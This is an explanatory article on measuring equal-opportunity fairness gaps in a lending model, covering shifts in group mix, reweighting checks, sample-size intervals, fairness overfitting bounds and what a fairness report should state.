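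The same reasoning applies to one group in two places, so a lender can use it to judge when a true positive rate measured at one branch will hold at another. If the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, the rate may stay the same even when the disease becomes more or less common. But the lender should expect the rate to change if the features cause the label, as when savings help people repay.

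### Following the group mix across American states

One consequence of a gap is easy to miss if a lender monitors only its overall results. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that if the features within each cell stay fixed, then

overall true positive rate = rate in group 0 + π × (rate in group 1 − rate in group 0),

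where π is group 1's share of all repayers. The overall rate follows a straight line as the mix of groups changes, and the size of the slope is the equal-opportunity gap. For the lender's original model π is 21% and the overall rate is 79.5%. At a branch where half the repayers belong to group 1, the overall rate would be about 73%, although the model treats each group exactly as before. If there were no gap, the overall rate would be the same at every branch.

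Taturyan and colleagues therefore define fairness as stability under changes in the mix. Their method trains many models, each on data reweighted to a different mix, then combines them to keep the overall rate near a chosen target. It guarantees a limit on the rate's distance from the target for every mix in a range, so the lender doesn't have to know the mix in advance. The limit is loosest at the extremes. If the training mixes are spread evenly over nearly the whole range, the rate may be almost three times as far from the target for a population of only one group as for an even mix.

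In their experiments on the Adult and COMPAS data, this method stayed closest to the target as the simulated mix changed, but it was not clearly fairer by the ordinary measure. With an equal-opportunity constraint on Adult, the methods' accuracies differed by at most half a percentage point, and their fairness gaps differed by no more than the variation between runs.

Taturyan and colleagues also trained models on census records from California to predict incomes, and tested them in 11 other states. They measured demographic parity by the share of people each model labelled positive. The new method again stayed closest to its target, while two standard fairness methods fell further below it in states with more white residents. But the new method's share also varied between states. They attribute this to the states differing in more than their racial mix, which means the guarantee's assumption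 failed in its first real test.

### Finding out what lies behind a difference

A lender that finds a gap at a new branch may want to know whether the applicants' features explain it. Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population to match one group on some variable, then comparing the reweighted figure with the group's own. In the home-ownership example, reweighting all 800 applicants until 25% are owners gives a true positive rate of 47%, exactly group 1's rate, so home ownership explains the whole gap.

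They applied this to prediction tasks that Ding and co-authors had built from the American Community Survey, comparing racial and ethnic groups. In predicting who earns more than $50,000, the available features accounted for much of the difference in performance between a group and the population. In predicting who has public health insurance, the features generally did not account for much of the difference, and adding each person's group as an input improved the model's predictions for nearly every group.

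A gap that this check explains may still be unacceptable. If people with the same features repay at the same rate whatever their group, any group-blind rule passes the check, even one that refuses every home owner. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the procedure can't distinguish a badly fitted model from a real difference between groups. If the test file is a biased selection of people, such as applicants whom an earlier model approved, both the plain comparison and the reweighted one can be invalid unless the lender knows how the selection worked.

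They conclude more broadly that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when representative data reflect real disparities, which is the infra-marginality objection again. For someone who accepts equal opportunity as the goal, the practical lesson is narrower. A gap of zero depends on both the model and the population, so the lender has to measure the gap again when the population changes.

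### What 80 repayers can show

Even real test data from the right branch may include very few people who count toward a group's true positive rate. In the loan example, the file has 1,000 applicants, but the rate for group 1 is calculated from just 80 repayers.

The usual approximate 95% interval for a rate p measured on n people is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For group 1, 50 approvals out of 80 give a rate of 62.5% ± 10.6 points (52% to 73%). For group 0, 252 out of 300 give 84% ± 4 points. The two uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the interval for the 21.5-point gap runs from about 10 to 33 points. The lender can be fairly sure that a gap exists, but not whether it is moderate or very large.

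Showing that a gap has closed is harder. If the lender retrains its model and then approves 84% of the repayers in each group, the measured gap is zero, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. Shrinking that margin to 2 points would take about 2,600 repayers in each group. If the base rate of repayment in group 1 is 20%, the lender would need to know the outcomes of about 13,000 applicants from that group to find 2,600 repayers.

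Balancing adds no information here. Full balancing gives group 1's repayers a total weight of 250, and software that treated this weight as a count of people would report a margin of error of 6 points for their approval rate instead of 10.6. Adding artificial repayers would understate the margin in the same way.

Random error also biases the measured gap upwards, because most studies report its absolute size. If a model really approves 84% of repayers in both groups, the measured gap on samples of 300 and 80 would still average nearly 4 points. Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap biases the result downwards. Suppose a lender tries 20 models that each approve 84% of repayers in one group and 74% in the other, a true gap of 10 points. Each model has about a 5% chance of a measured gap below 2 points. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 has a gap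 that small is about two in three, and the lender will choose such a model if there is one.

### Fairness overfitting

A training algorithm chooses among far more models, because it adjusts many parameters to fit one set of records. Overfitting usually means that a model is more accurate on its training records than on new ones. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern for fairness. They trained neural networks on the COMPAS data, with gender as the group, using ordinary training and three methods that penalise unfairness. In every case the gap between the groups was larger on new data than on the training data, especially when there were few training records. Some of the fairness methods made this difference between new and training data slightly smaller, but others made it larger, sometimes twice as large as under ordinary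 training.

Tuning a penalty until the training gap between groups disappears may partly fit the model to peculiarities of the sample, so some of the gap may return on new data.

Laakom and colleagues prove a limit on the discrepancy for demographic parity. In its simplest form, with n training records of which n₀ and n₁ belong to the two groups, the average discrepancy is at most about

√( n/2 × (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))² × I ).

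I is the mutual information between the trained model and the features and groups in its training records. It measures how much someone could learn about the records by inspecting the model. A model that ignores its data has I = 0 and can't overfit, while one that memorises its records has a very large I.

For 1,000 records the bound depends heavily on the balance between groups:

| Group sizes | Largest average discrepancy if I = 1 | If I = 10 |
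|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 600 / 400 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 950 / 50 | 0.45 | No useful limit |

I is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.4 bits. Collecting data on more people from the smaller group tightens the limit, but giving more weight to the existing records does not, because n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of records and reweighting leaves them unchanged.

The bound is looser for equal opportunity, which depends only on positives. Treating the lender's 380 repayers as the whole sample, in groups of 300 and 80, gives a limit of 0.21 when I is 1, more than twice the limit for all 1,000 applicants. Ten nats is only 14 bits, which is very little for a model with thousands of parameters, so this version of the bound is usually too loose to use.

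Laakom and colleagues acknowledge this and derive a second kind of bound. They suppose that the training records come in pairs, with a coin toss deciding which record of each pair to train on. The bound depends on how much can be learned about the tosses from the trained model, which is easier to estimate for large networks. They report that these bounds follow the measured discrepancies closely on COMPAS and Adult, and they extend the analysis to equalized odds.

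The paper's bound also covers only the difference between the training gap and the average gap that the same model would show on fresh samples of the same size from the same population. It doesn't apply to a new branch, and the gap itself can be large even when this difference is small.

### What a PAC-Bayesian bound guarantees

PAC-Bayesian bounds take a different approach to the same problem. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the bounds hold with a chosen probability for the lender's actual sample, not just on average. They apply to a lender that picks a rule at random from a distribution of rules, Q, for each applicant. Before seeing the data, somebody must fix a reference distribution, P. A standard form of the theorem, applied to the n repayers in one group, says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true and the measured approval rates differ by at most

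√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where the KL divergence measures how far training has moved the rules from the reference. The limit holds for every Q at once, so the lender may choose its rules after seeing how they perform, and it needs no separate test data.

These advantages come with a large loss of precision. Suppose training moves the rules by 10 nats. To be 95% sure about both groups together, the lender has to allow an error of 32 points for group 1's 80 repayers and 17 points for group 0's 300. If the measured gap is zero, the lender can then conclude only that the true gap is below 49 points. With ten times as many repayers in each group, that limit falls to 16 points. If the lender can keep some repayers out of training, the ordinary interval on that held-out data is much tighter.

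### When the weights stop mattering

Balancing is also harder with large neural networks, which often have enough parameters to fit every training record, including the unusual ones. If a model makes no mistakes on those records, the balancing weights have no errors to correct.

The simplest case is a rule that gives each applicant the label of the most similar past applicant. Counting one past applicant three times doesn't change who is most similar, so the predictions stay the same. Extra weight can change a small model's predictions because the model can't fit every past applicant exactly. If it must give one score to a group of identical applicants, half of whom repaid, the best score is 50%, and giving the repayers three times the weight raises it to 75%.

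For a linear model, we can show exactly how the effect disappears. Suppose the model has more parameters than there are records, and the algorithm starts with all parameters at zero and reduces the squared error a little at each step. A step changes the parameters by

step size × the sum over records of (weight × error × features).

The weights change how much each record contributes, but the parameters are always a combination of the records' feature vectors. Only one such combination fits all the labels perfectly, so training that continues until the fit is perfect ends at the same model whatever the weights were, as long as none is zero. The lender's balanced and unbalanced files would therefore produce the same decisions and the same gap.

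Networks aren't linear, and the loss functions that most classifiers use never quite reach zero. But a similar result holds for linear classifiers with the usual logarithmic loss. If the classes are separable, the boundary between them settles in the same place for any positive weights, given enough training.

The weights can still have an effect if the lender stops training early or penalises large parameters, since both prevent a perfect fit. Duplicating records is the same as weighting them, but discarding records from the larger cells works differently, because the model is no longer trained on the discarded records.

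An engineer can't detect the problem from the training data. A network that fits every record approves 100% of the repayers in both groups, so its training gap is zero and a penalty on that gap has no effect. The engineer can only tell whether balancing did anything by measuring the gap on held-out repayers.

### What a test of equal opportunity should report

A bare statement that a model has an equal-opportunity gap of, say, 2 points leaves out most of what a reader needs.

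The report should state who the people in the test were, where and when they applied, and whether they include all applicants or only those the lender approved. The test records should be real, even if the training records were not. If the lender plans to use the model elsewhere, the test should use records of people from there.

A report of the fairness gap should say where the labels came from. "Repaid" might mean that a borrower missed no payments in two years, or it might be another model's prediction for people who never received a loan. If the labels are biased against one group, measuring the gap more precisely won't remove that bias from the result.

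It should give the number of positives in each group before any weighting. The total number of records is a poor substitute. For example, the lender had 1,000 applicants but only 80 repayers.

Finally, it should give an interval for the gap, calculated on people whose data was not used to train the model, set its thresholds or choose it over others. To claim a gap of at most 5 points, a lender should check that the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. With true positive rates around 84%, that takes at least 410 repayers in each group, even if the measured gap is zero.
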